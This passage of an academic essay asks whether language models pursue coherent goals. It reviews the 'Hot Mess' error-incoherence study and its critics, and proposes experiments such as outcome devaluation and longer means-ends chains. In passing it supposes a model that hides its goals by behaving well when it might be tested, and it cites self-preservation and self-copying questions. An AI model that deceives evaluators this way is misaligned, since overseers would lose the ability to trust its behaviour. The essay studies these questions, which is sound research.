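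Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in how language models fail.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A model that attempts the same task many times can fail the same way each time or in different ways. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. With squared errors,

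error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals cover all the questions in a set. A value of 0 means every error is perfectly repeatable, and 1 means the errors cancel out on average.

Suppose the task is to write code that passes a test, and each attempt scores 1 or 0. If the model passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p).

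| Model | Passes the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Large | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The large model makes an eighth as many errors as the small model and has lower variance, but its error-incoherence is more than four times as high. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it depends on how the remaining errors are distributed among the tests. If we add a second test that the large model never passes, its total error rises to 1.10 while its variance stays at 0.09, so its error-incoherence drops to 0.08.

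### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the MMLU exam, 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and multiple-choice questions on topics such as self-preservation, where the answer labelled as safe counted as correct. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times.

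The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and every kind of task, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. Among the Qwen3 models, the relationship between length and error-incoherence was almost the same at every size, although the larger models got more questions right.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model switching between two answers will probably take longer to settle on one, and some questions may have more answers that a long argument can make plausible. When the researchers instead gave the models larger reasoning budgets,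 error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on the MMLU questions that took the least reasoning but stayed level or rose on those that took the most, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

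Ordinary learning could produce this pattern without any change in how models pursue goals. On hard questions, a larger model goes from usually wrong to sometimes right, which raises error-incoherence, as in the step from the small to the medium model in the table. On easy questions, error-incoherence falls because the larger model stops making occasional slips, and its remaining errors are mostly on questions it always gets wrong, due to a firm misconception or a mistake in the answer key.

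Averaging several attempts also reduces error-incoherence. For o4-mini on GPQA, the researchers averaged the probabilities from up to 32 attempts. Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same, which follows mathematically. For the medium model in the table, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and the error-incoherence from 0.60 to about 0.16. Averaging doesn't change the underlying model, so error-incoherence can't directly measure whether the model has a goal. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for an agent, because many actions can't be undone and retried.

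### Learning to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to find out whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. The objective was the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape of the bowl, which curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A hand-written optimizer moved downhill in steps of length 0.005. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each of which started at a random point and ran for 4,096 steps, and held back a tenth for checking.

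The researchers wrote each position and the optimizer's next step as strings of digits and signs. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the step from the position. The models ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters. In training, they saw only positions from the optimizer's own paths. In the test, each model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps, adding its predicted step to its position each time, so an early mistake could affect every later step.

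Larger models predicted the next step better, followed the optimizer's path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. Both bias and variance shrank with size, but bias shrank much faster, so the error that remained in the larger models was mostly variance. Error-incoherence also rose as the paths got longer, but it levelled off earlier in the smaller models because they lost the path and got stuck. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to keep up a long, coherent sequence of actions.

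If so, this is the order of learning that the immature-planner reading needs. But "variance" means something different in this experiment. It is how widely the end points scatter across different starting points, because the models always took their most probable step and so always reached the same end point from the same start. Bias is how far the average end point lies from the bottom of the bowl. If the starting points surround the bottom evenly, a model that never moves has almost no bias, because its end points average out at the bottom, and nearly all its error is variance. So low bias alone is not evidence that a model has learned the objective. The larger models clearly learned something about it, since they also finished closer to the bottom, but the different rates for bias and variance are weaker evidence about the order of learning than they seem.

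The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a tendency to aim for some other point, so their improvement is little evidence about models that might have such a tendency. The objection is right about rival goals. The experiment can at most show how a model comes to pursue the objective in its training data, and elicited utilities may be nothing like that objective.

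### What a rising share of variance says about goals

The same post argues that Hägele and colleagues emphasised their results selectively, since error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of their experiments. It also gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error is variance, but its total error is so small that it could be extremely good at pursuing a harmful goal.

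Two of the study's authors replied in the comments. One conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The other apologised for the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, arguing that two of the three kinds of experiment on scale showed a clear rise, and that the imaginary model would be safer than one with consistent errors because its failures wouldn't serve the same wrong goal each time. However, the two kinds that showed a rise were the survey and the synthetic optimizer. For language models answering real questions, the evidence on scale is mixed, and Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent in the revised blog post.

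Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the study's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend, with larger models more consistent. They also found that error-incoherence can give counterintuitive results. One comes from the study's main formula for multiple-choice questions, which uses logarithms instead of squared differences. When a model answers with a single letter, as the Qwen3 models did, this formula counts nearly all the error as variance whenever the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model improves from 40% right to 60% on a question with two options, its error-incoherence rises from 0.67 to almost exactly 1. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with squared errors, which don't produce this jump, so the jump can't fully explain the trends.

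Bias depends on a target that the experimenters choose, which is the more basic problem for the question of goals. The model from the first section picks A over B 84% of the time. If the experimenters count A as correct, its error is 0.16, its variance is 0.13 and its error-incoherence is 0.84. If they count B as correct, its variance is still 0.13 but its error is 0.84, so its error-incoherence is 0.16, even though the model's goals and planner are the same.

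Bias need not come from a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception, not a desire to answer wrongly. Variance also doesn't show that a model lacks a goal. The best strategy for winning at rock-paper-scissors is to play at random, and a model with a goal can also vary because it lost track of its instructions in a long task or failed to look something up. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates these last two causes from a real fault in a model's values and predicts that lost instructions explain most of the inconsistency, but it offers no data.

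One author replied that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the goal affects the tasks in the study. Strong preferences about animals or politics would give a model no reason to get a physics question wrong, and a model that hides its goals would behave well whenever it might be under test. The questions about self-preservation come closest to a real conflict. On one about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, which suggests that it had no settled preference on that question. This doesn't show that it had none elsewhere, because Hägele and colleagues chose the example for its variance, which was among the highest in the set.

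Total variance is more useful than variance's share of the error. The immature-planner reading predicts that variance due to poor planning will shrink as models improve, and it did in the Qwen3 results, though slowly on hard questions. But a model with no goals of its own would also become more consistent as it learned the right answers.

### Consistency in newer models

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the decomposition on newer ones. The closest work is by Graham and colleagues, who tested 16 chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, without using a target. They wrote 175 open-ended questions on which a coherent model should have a settled view, such as whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet, or what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. Each model answered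 each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

If p is the share of answers in a position, the spread is

H = −Σ p ln p

and e^H is the effective number of positions. Twenty compatible answers give 1, and a 19-to-1 split gives about 1.22. The chat models averaged 1.06. Depending on the model, between 71% and 94% of the questions produced no contradiction at all.

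These models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, so some of the inconsistency in other studies may come from ambiguous questions or from indifference. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o could choose a neutral option when comparing nations, and it did so every time. If it had been forced to choose between A and B, its indifference would have looked like a weak preference or noise. However, Graham and colleagues note that the questions they count as clear are largely the ones developers train models to answer consistently. A model trained to give a set reply about copying itself would therefore score as well as one with a firm intention.

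They also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow data, such as insecure code or answers that exploit a scoring rule. All but the versions with ordinary data mixed into their training contradicted themselves more than the chat models did. When asked about goals its developers didn't intend, the insecure-code model claimed in one answer to want maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place. That model and two others also got worse at school mathematics, but most did not. A model can therefore become much less consistent while its general ability stays the same, which is a problem for anyone who treats consistency as a sign of planning skill.

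### Whether next-word prediction rules out consistent preferences

Some philosophers doubt that scale could ever remove the inconsistency completely. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a next-word predictor must have intransitive preferences, meaning preferences that form cycles. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then either outputs the most probable one or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein assumes that these probabilities respect meaning, so that "yes" to a question is as probable as "no" to its opposite. He also assumes that the model is uncertain which ranking of the options should guide its answer:

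| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.4 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.2 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.2 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.2 |

The rankings that place X above Y have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that place Y above Z and those that place Z above X. A model that always gives the most probable answer will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Someone could charge it a small fee for each of three swaps, Y for X, X for Z and Z for Y, leaving it with what it had at the start and less money.

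The example is valid, but it doesn't show that every uncertain model will choose in a circle. Goldstein says that spreading the probability over enough rankings is sufficient, but the Thurstonian model from the first section is a counterexample. It gives every ranking some probability, yet in every pair the option with the higher mean utility wins more than half the time. A language model whose preferences follow this model and that gives its most probable answer therefore never chooses in a circle. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles were rare in the largest models they tested.

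Goldstein's argument is stronger for models that sample their answers at random, because any uncertainty then produces an occasional cycle. Cycles become rarer as the options move further apart in utility. If three outcomes are one standard deviation apart, three separate choices form a cycle about 4% of the time, and at two standard deviations this falls to about 0.05%. So the means-ends gap may never close completely in such a model, but it could become too small to matter.

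More fundamentally, Goldstein argues that picking the most likely continuation is a different task from picking the action with the highest expected value. But one network could do both by calculating the expected value of each option and then giving almost all its probability to the word that names the best one. Training on human text discourages such certainty because people disagree. Outcome-based training doesn't, since a model earns the most reward by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward. Goldstein also accepts that a model can stay consistent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier choices and build on them.

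Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would probably show that models' goals are imperfect rather than absent. Goldstein grants that people's preferences may be intransitive too, and that most philosophers allow an agent some incoherence. But he thinks that human lapses distort an underlying tendency to pursue what we want, whereas a language model follows its word probabilities. That explanation leaves out what produces the probabilities. A person's movements follow nerve signals, and we can still ask whether a goal produced those signals. Similarly, a model's word probabilities might come from weighing outcomes or from remembering what people usually say. We can't tell which from cycles in its preferences, because a model that drew its answers from a memorised ranking of football clubs would produce cycles as often as one that cared who won.

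## Experiments that would separate the two readings

Experiments could change one thing at a time, such as where the goal comes from, how long the plan is or how much the outcome is worth, and test whether the model's choice of means changes with it. This would be better evidence than consistent preferences, which can't show that a model has goals because a memorised ranking would be just as consistent.

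The six tests below build on the worked example, in which A leads to the good outcome with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.2, and the model's utilities imply that it should choose A about 84% of the time. Before running any of them, the experimenter has to check that the model accepts the stated probabilities, believes its choice matters and doesn't object to either means. It also helps to pick outcomes that the model ranks differently from how it expects most people to rank them. Otherwise a model that only reproduces human opinion could pass, because people's opinions about means usually fit their opinions about ends.

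### Test 1: an assigned goal and the model's own

The model faces the same problem twice. In one version, the prompt instructs it to bring about the good outcome. In the other, the prompt gives no goal, and the good outcome is one that the model ranked highly in an earlier conversation.

If the same unreliable planner handles both instructed goals and the model's own, it should make similar mistakes on both. A model that picks A, the option that leads to the outcome, 70% of the time under instruction should also pick it about 70% of the time when the outcome is one it prefers. On the absent-goal reading, the second figure should be 50%, provided A and B are equally appealing in themselves.

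*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about arguments for AI catastrophe, describes a system that would show this drop. A helpful assistant could take a goal from each prompt and plan well for it, without any preferences that carry over between conversations. It might set reminders in one conversation so that a user is on time for a meeting next Thursday, and investigate a scientific question in another.

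A smaller drop would be harder to interpret, because an instruction may influence the model's choices more strongly than a preference does. If a model picks A 98% of the time under instruction and 84% without one, its preference for the outcome may just be weaker than its tendency to follow instructions. The version without a goal may also be ambiguous, and the model could then guess what the experimenter wants. A third version, which instructs the model to pursue the outcome it ranks lower, would help with both problems. If the model's preferences function as goals, they should interfere with following that instruction, and the model should do somewhat worse than when the instruction matches its ranking.

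Yamin and colleagues came fairly close to this test in their medical study, which covered both costs the models professed and costs the researchers assigned. But they reported one result as percentages and the other as a correlation, so we can't compare the two directly.

### Test 2: help for the planner

A planner that fails because it loses track of a causal link should do better when the prompt states the link. The experimenter could also give the model its own probability estimate, or let the model reason in writing before it answers. On the immature-planner reading, this help should raise how often the model chooses A from 50% towards 84%. On the absent-goal reading, it should improve the model's choices only in the version with an assigned goal.

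The results so far are mixed. The medical decisions became more consistent when the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, and reasoning made five of six models more consistent when comparing outcomes. But in the incentive experiment, which stated the causal link outright, the models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred, even with written reasoning.

A positive result could mislead, because helping the model plan can also supply the goal. "A leads to more lives saved" reads like a recommendation. Written reasoning can have the same effect, since a model could easily write "saving lives matters, so I should choose A" whatever its own ranking. One control is to remind the model of its earlier ranking, truthfully in half the cases and falsely in the others. If it follows false reminders as readily as true ones, it is relying on the text of the reminder rather than on its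 earlier ranking.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a more general control for claims that a language model is anxious or depressed, since the model may only be giving the answers that its training text makes likely. At least two models from other developers read the same material and predict the response. If they predict it correctly, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4's anxiety score rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three outside models predicted the direction and size of both changes for a person reading those texts.

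In a means-ends test, the outside models would see the prompt but not the tested model's utilities. If they predicted the tested model's choice of means as well as its utilities did, a closed means-ends gap would be weak evidence that the utilities were guiding that choice.

### Test 3: longer chains from means to end

The causal links in this test should be arbitrary, so that the model can't have learned from human writing that a particular token is good. For example, a red token might open box 4, which might hold a voucher for a particular outcome. Each token should lead to the better outcome in half the problems, so that a preference for red cancels out.

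Suppose the planner follows each link correctly with probability 0.9, and any failure along the way leaves it with a coin toss. If the model otherwise always chooses what its preferences imply, then with n links the share of choices that match the derived preference is

P(match) = 0.9ⁿ + ½ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = ½ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ

The table also covers a weaker preference, which would produce a match only 84% of the time even if every step succeeded.

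| Links | All steps succeed | Match, strong preference | Match, weaker preference | Match, no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 81% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 90.5% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 83% | 72% | 50% |
| 8 | 43% | 72% | 65% | 50% |
| 16 | 19% | 59% | 56% | 50% |

The two readings' predictions differ most on short chains and converge as the chain grows. A hundred choices would easily distinguish 83% from 50% at four links, but the experimenter would need a few hundred at 16 links. The incentive experiment found no detectable effect, even though it tested a one-link chain, where a planner with immature instrumental reasoning should do best.

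The figure of 0.9 is an illustration. Running the same chains with an assigned goal would give the real curve. If the immature-planner reading is right, the model's own preferences should produce a curve of roughly the same shape. Strong current models may need much longer chains to show a clear drop. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the match rate is 98% at four links and falls to 83% at about 42.

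How the match rate falls with chain length also depends on what happens when a link is misread. If a misread link reverses the answer instead of leaving a coin toss, the match rates at one, two and four links are 90%, 82% and 70%. A planner that can only see one link ahead would score 95% at one link and 50% on longer chains, so someone who tested only long chains could mistake it for a model with no goal.

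Accuracy could fall on longer chains even if the model isn't planning. With familiar causes, such as studying, good grades and a good job, a model that relies on how favourably people speak of each state might also do best on short chains, because people associate an outcome more strongly with nearby causes than with distant ones. Using arbitrary links removes this explanation. The shorter problems should also include irrelevant links, so that all the prompts are equally long.

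### Test 4: changing the value of an end

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because earlier rewards have made pressing automatic. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this by reducing the value of the food after the rats had learned to press for it. The basic design, called outcome devaluation, has three stages:

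1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The rats receive pellets without pressing anything, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. They come to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days.
3. The rats can press the lever again, but pressing produces nothing.

In Stage 3, the lever must not produce pellets. If it did, each unpleasant pellet could teach the rat to stop pressing, whether or not it had been pressing to get food. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

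Rats in these experiments press the lever less. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that a goal-directed animal presses only if it currently values what pressing produces. An animal acting out of habit keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat.

Long practice can turn an action into a habit, but predictability matters too. About 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit when the lever is always available. In one experiment Bouton describes, only half of the tones that signalled a chance of food led to any, and after about 1,054 rewarded presses rats were still pressing to get the food rather than out of habit. When every tone led to food, a habit formed. Developers reward some language model responses very reliably, such as polite offers of help, and these might persist like habits even in a model with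 goals. It would therefore be safer to test choices that training is unlikely to have covered.

A general loss of appetite would also reduce pressing. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* controls for this with two levers that produce different foods. After rats had eaten their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less than the other. A test on a language model likewise needs two outcomes, only one of which loses its value.

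In the 1990s, Balleine and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. They apparently had to learn from experience that the pellets were worth less to them in that state. An experimenter testing a language model should therefore elicit its utilities again after the change, to confirm that the outcome has lost value.

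In the worked example, suppose the model learns that the good outcome has a serious side effect, and its utility falls from 2 to −2 while the other outcome stays at 0. Then V(A) is −1.4 and V(B) is −0.4, so the model should choose A 16% of the time instead of 84%. On the immature-planner reading, its choices should move in that direction without further training on A and B. On the absent-goal reading, they should not change unless the prompt leads the model to consider the side effect when judging A and B.

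### Devaluation and language models

Nobody seems to have published a devaluation experiment on a language model. Schulz and Scheuber designed one to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour, but have not run it. In their design, two identical copies of an agent earn rewards for responding to cues, one over a short training period and the other over a long one. The researchers then devalue the reward, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agents that it is worthless, and test both agents without feedback.

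Schulz and Scheuber would also test a "told copy", which reads about the training history without going through the training. If it behaves like the trained agent, the result can't be distinguished from the effect of reading a description. They warn that behaviour alone won't settle much, because a model can solve a simple task in many ways. Their most informative step is to disable the network's pathway from cue to response, which is possible only if researchers can tell that pathway apart from the goal-directed one.

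*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a related test that also has not been run yet. A model would explore a maze while researchers push its activations in a "positive" direction when it finds gold and a "negative" one when it finds mould, and later swap the two directions. The swap would give the model new feedback on its moves, which a devaluation test has to avoid because such feedback could change even a habit.

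Researchers have run one related experiment, the two-step task. Each of two first choices usually leads to its own place but occasionally to the other's, and a second choice there may yield treasure. If an unusual transition leads to treasure, a learner that repeats rewarded actions makes the same first choice again, but one that uses the layout switches, because the other first choice leads to that place more often. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each and concluded that GPT-3 used the layout. *CogBench* (2024) uses the task to measure how much language models more generally do so. But the prompt supplies the goal of finding treasure, and the treasure never loses its value during the task.

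A model could also pass a devaluation test without looking ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses learners that store how often each action leads to each outcome and combine those frequencies with current values. Suppose action A opens a box with the good outcome and action B opens a box with the bad one. If the outcomes swap values, both this learner and a full planner switch to B. If the boxes swap contents, the planner switches, but the learner keeps choosing A until it updates its stored frequencies. The experimenter should therefore test each change separately. Passing only the first test would still be evidence against the absent-goal reading, since the model's choices would depend on what it currently values, but its planning would be limited.

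### Rewriting utilities by training

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities directly, in a procedure they call utility control. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to have the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a representative group of people who deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B, which played six citizens for each question. The profiles came from US census data, apart from party, which the researchers assigned at random. If a share p of the citizens preferred option A, training minimised

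−p × log P(A) − (1 − p) × log P(B)

which is lowest when the model's own probability of answering A equals p. A second term kept its activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly fell. The test questions paired outcomes in new ways, but the model had probably seen the outcomes themselves in training. The researchers trained it on 80% of the 12,746 questions, and each of the 373 outcomes appeared in about 68 questions on average.

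This could have been the first half of a devaluation experiment, but Mazeika and colleagues report no test of whether preferences over means changed to match. They did repeat the open-ended questions, but those are about ends. The model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before, and they take this as a sign that it still uses its utilities. However, the highest-utility option may be the same before and after on many questions, since the model already agreed with the assembly on most of them. Counting only the questions where that option changed would show whether free-form answers followed the new ranking.

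Researchers could complete the test by rerunning the instrumentality experiment on the trained model, using outcomes whose preference order had changed. They should also give an untrained copy the assembly's preferences in its prompt, as in Schulz and Scheuber's told-copy control. Even then, training on an outcome could change the model's ratings of causes closely associated with it without any reasoning about means, so arbitrary links between causes and outcomes would again be better than familiar ones.

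A negative result would be hard to interpret too, because narrowly fine-tuned models often contradict themselves, as Graham and colleagues found in October 2026. GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times it was asked to describe itself, but a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, often said it was Hitler when asked who it was. But it was equally likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?". The training seems to have made Hitler come up everywhere, without giving the model a stable identity.

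If researchers try to install a goal in this way and the model doesn't choose means that serve it, its planning may have failed, or it may have had no stable goal to plan for. The training may also have damaged the model more generally, since some of these models lost up to 20 points on a school mathematics test. Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the contradictions but did not remove them. Mixing in ordinary data worked better, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials. Utility control covers many subjects, so it may do less harm, but researchers should check for contradictions before they test the model's choice of means.

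### Test 5: blocking the usual means

Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it, but the lever is now six steps away. The rat could walk three steps and paw the air, or walk all six and press the lever. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses this example to introduce two properties. A system has internal coherence if we predict its behaviour better by treating it as directed at a stable end. It has behavioural flexibility if it can get around obstacles to its end.

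A system can be coherent without being flexible. For example, a cactus's spines serve to deter animals, but it grows them even in a greenhouse with no animals. A system whose goals kept changing could be flexible but not very coherent. An immature planner has a stable end but limited flexibility in pursuing it. On the absent-goal reading, a model may be very flexible in pursuing whatever a prompt asks for, but its elicited utilities do not correspond to any stable end.

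One experiment would give a model a routine task with an optional extra, such as a form for donating to a cause. The cause would be one the model ranks high in one run and a different one it ranks low in another. The form would fail, but the task materials would include a second, permitted way to donate. The immature-planner reading predicts that the model will find the second way more often for causes it prefers, even if it rarely finds it for any cause. The absent-goal reading predicts no difference between the causes.

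The difference between the rates for preferred causes and other causes is more informative than the overall rate, because developers train agents to persist with tasks, which could produce a high rate for every cause. Finding the alternative 12% of the time for preferred causes and 4% for the others would be better evidence of a goal than finding it 90% of the time for both. The alternative also has to be clearly permissible, because a model may refuse a dubious workaround however much it values the outcome. Everitt and colleagues made half-built towers collapse to test persistence with an assigned goal, which provides evidence about a model's flexibility but not about its own goals.

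### Test 6: training on unrelated outcomes

The last test applies the unrelated training proposed earlier to planning. Researchers would train the model on tasks such as planning delivery routes, with every goal stated in the prompt, and then give it the original choices again. Under either reading, the model could get better at pursuing assigned goals, but only the immature-planner reading predicts that its choices will also move towards the preferences it had before training.

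Even unrelated training could produce misleading results, because it might teach the model to treat every choice as a planning exercise and to assume a conventional goal when the prompt omits one. This is another reason to include outcomes that the model ranks differently than most people do. If its choices move towards the popular outcome instead of the one it prefers, it has learned to guess the intended goal.

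The comparison also needs an identical copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on material that involves no planning. Schulz and Scheuber recommend such a control because the training procedure can itself change a model's behaviour. Given the results of Graham and colleagues, the training should mix several subjects. If choices for assigned goals improved but choices based on the model's own preferences stayed at 50%, a defender of the immature-planner reading would have to say that the planner still had no access to those preferences.

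### The tests and their predictions

| Test | If the planner is immature | If the goals are absent | Run on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assigned goal and own preference | Similar mistakes in both versions | Good choices for the assigned goal, 50% for the model's own | In part, in the medical study |
| 2. Help for the planner | The gap narrows in both versions | Only the assigned version improves | In part, with stated probabilities and with written reasoning |
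| 3. Longer chains | 95%, 90.5% and 83% at one, two and four links | 50% at every length | One-link case only, in the incentive experiment; longer tasks with assigned goals |
| 4. Changed value of an end | The choice of means follows without retraining | The choice of means stays the same | Apparently not; utility control changed the ends, with no reported test of means |
| 5. Usual means blocked | The model finds another means more often for outcomes it prefers | No difference between outcomes | In part, with an assigned goal |
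| 6. Training on unrelated outcomes | Choices move towards the earlier preferences | Only choices for assigned goals improve | Apparently not; PaperGuide tested transfer to an assigned goal |
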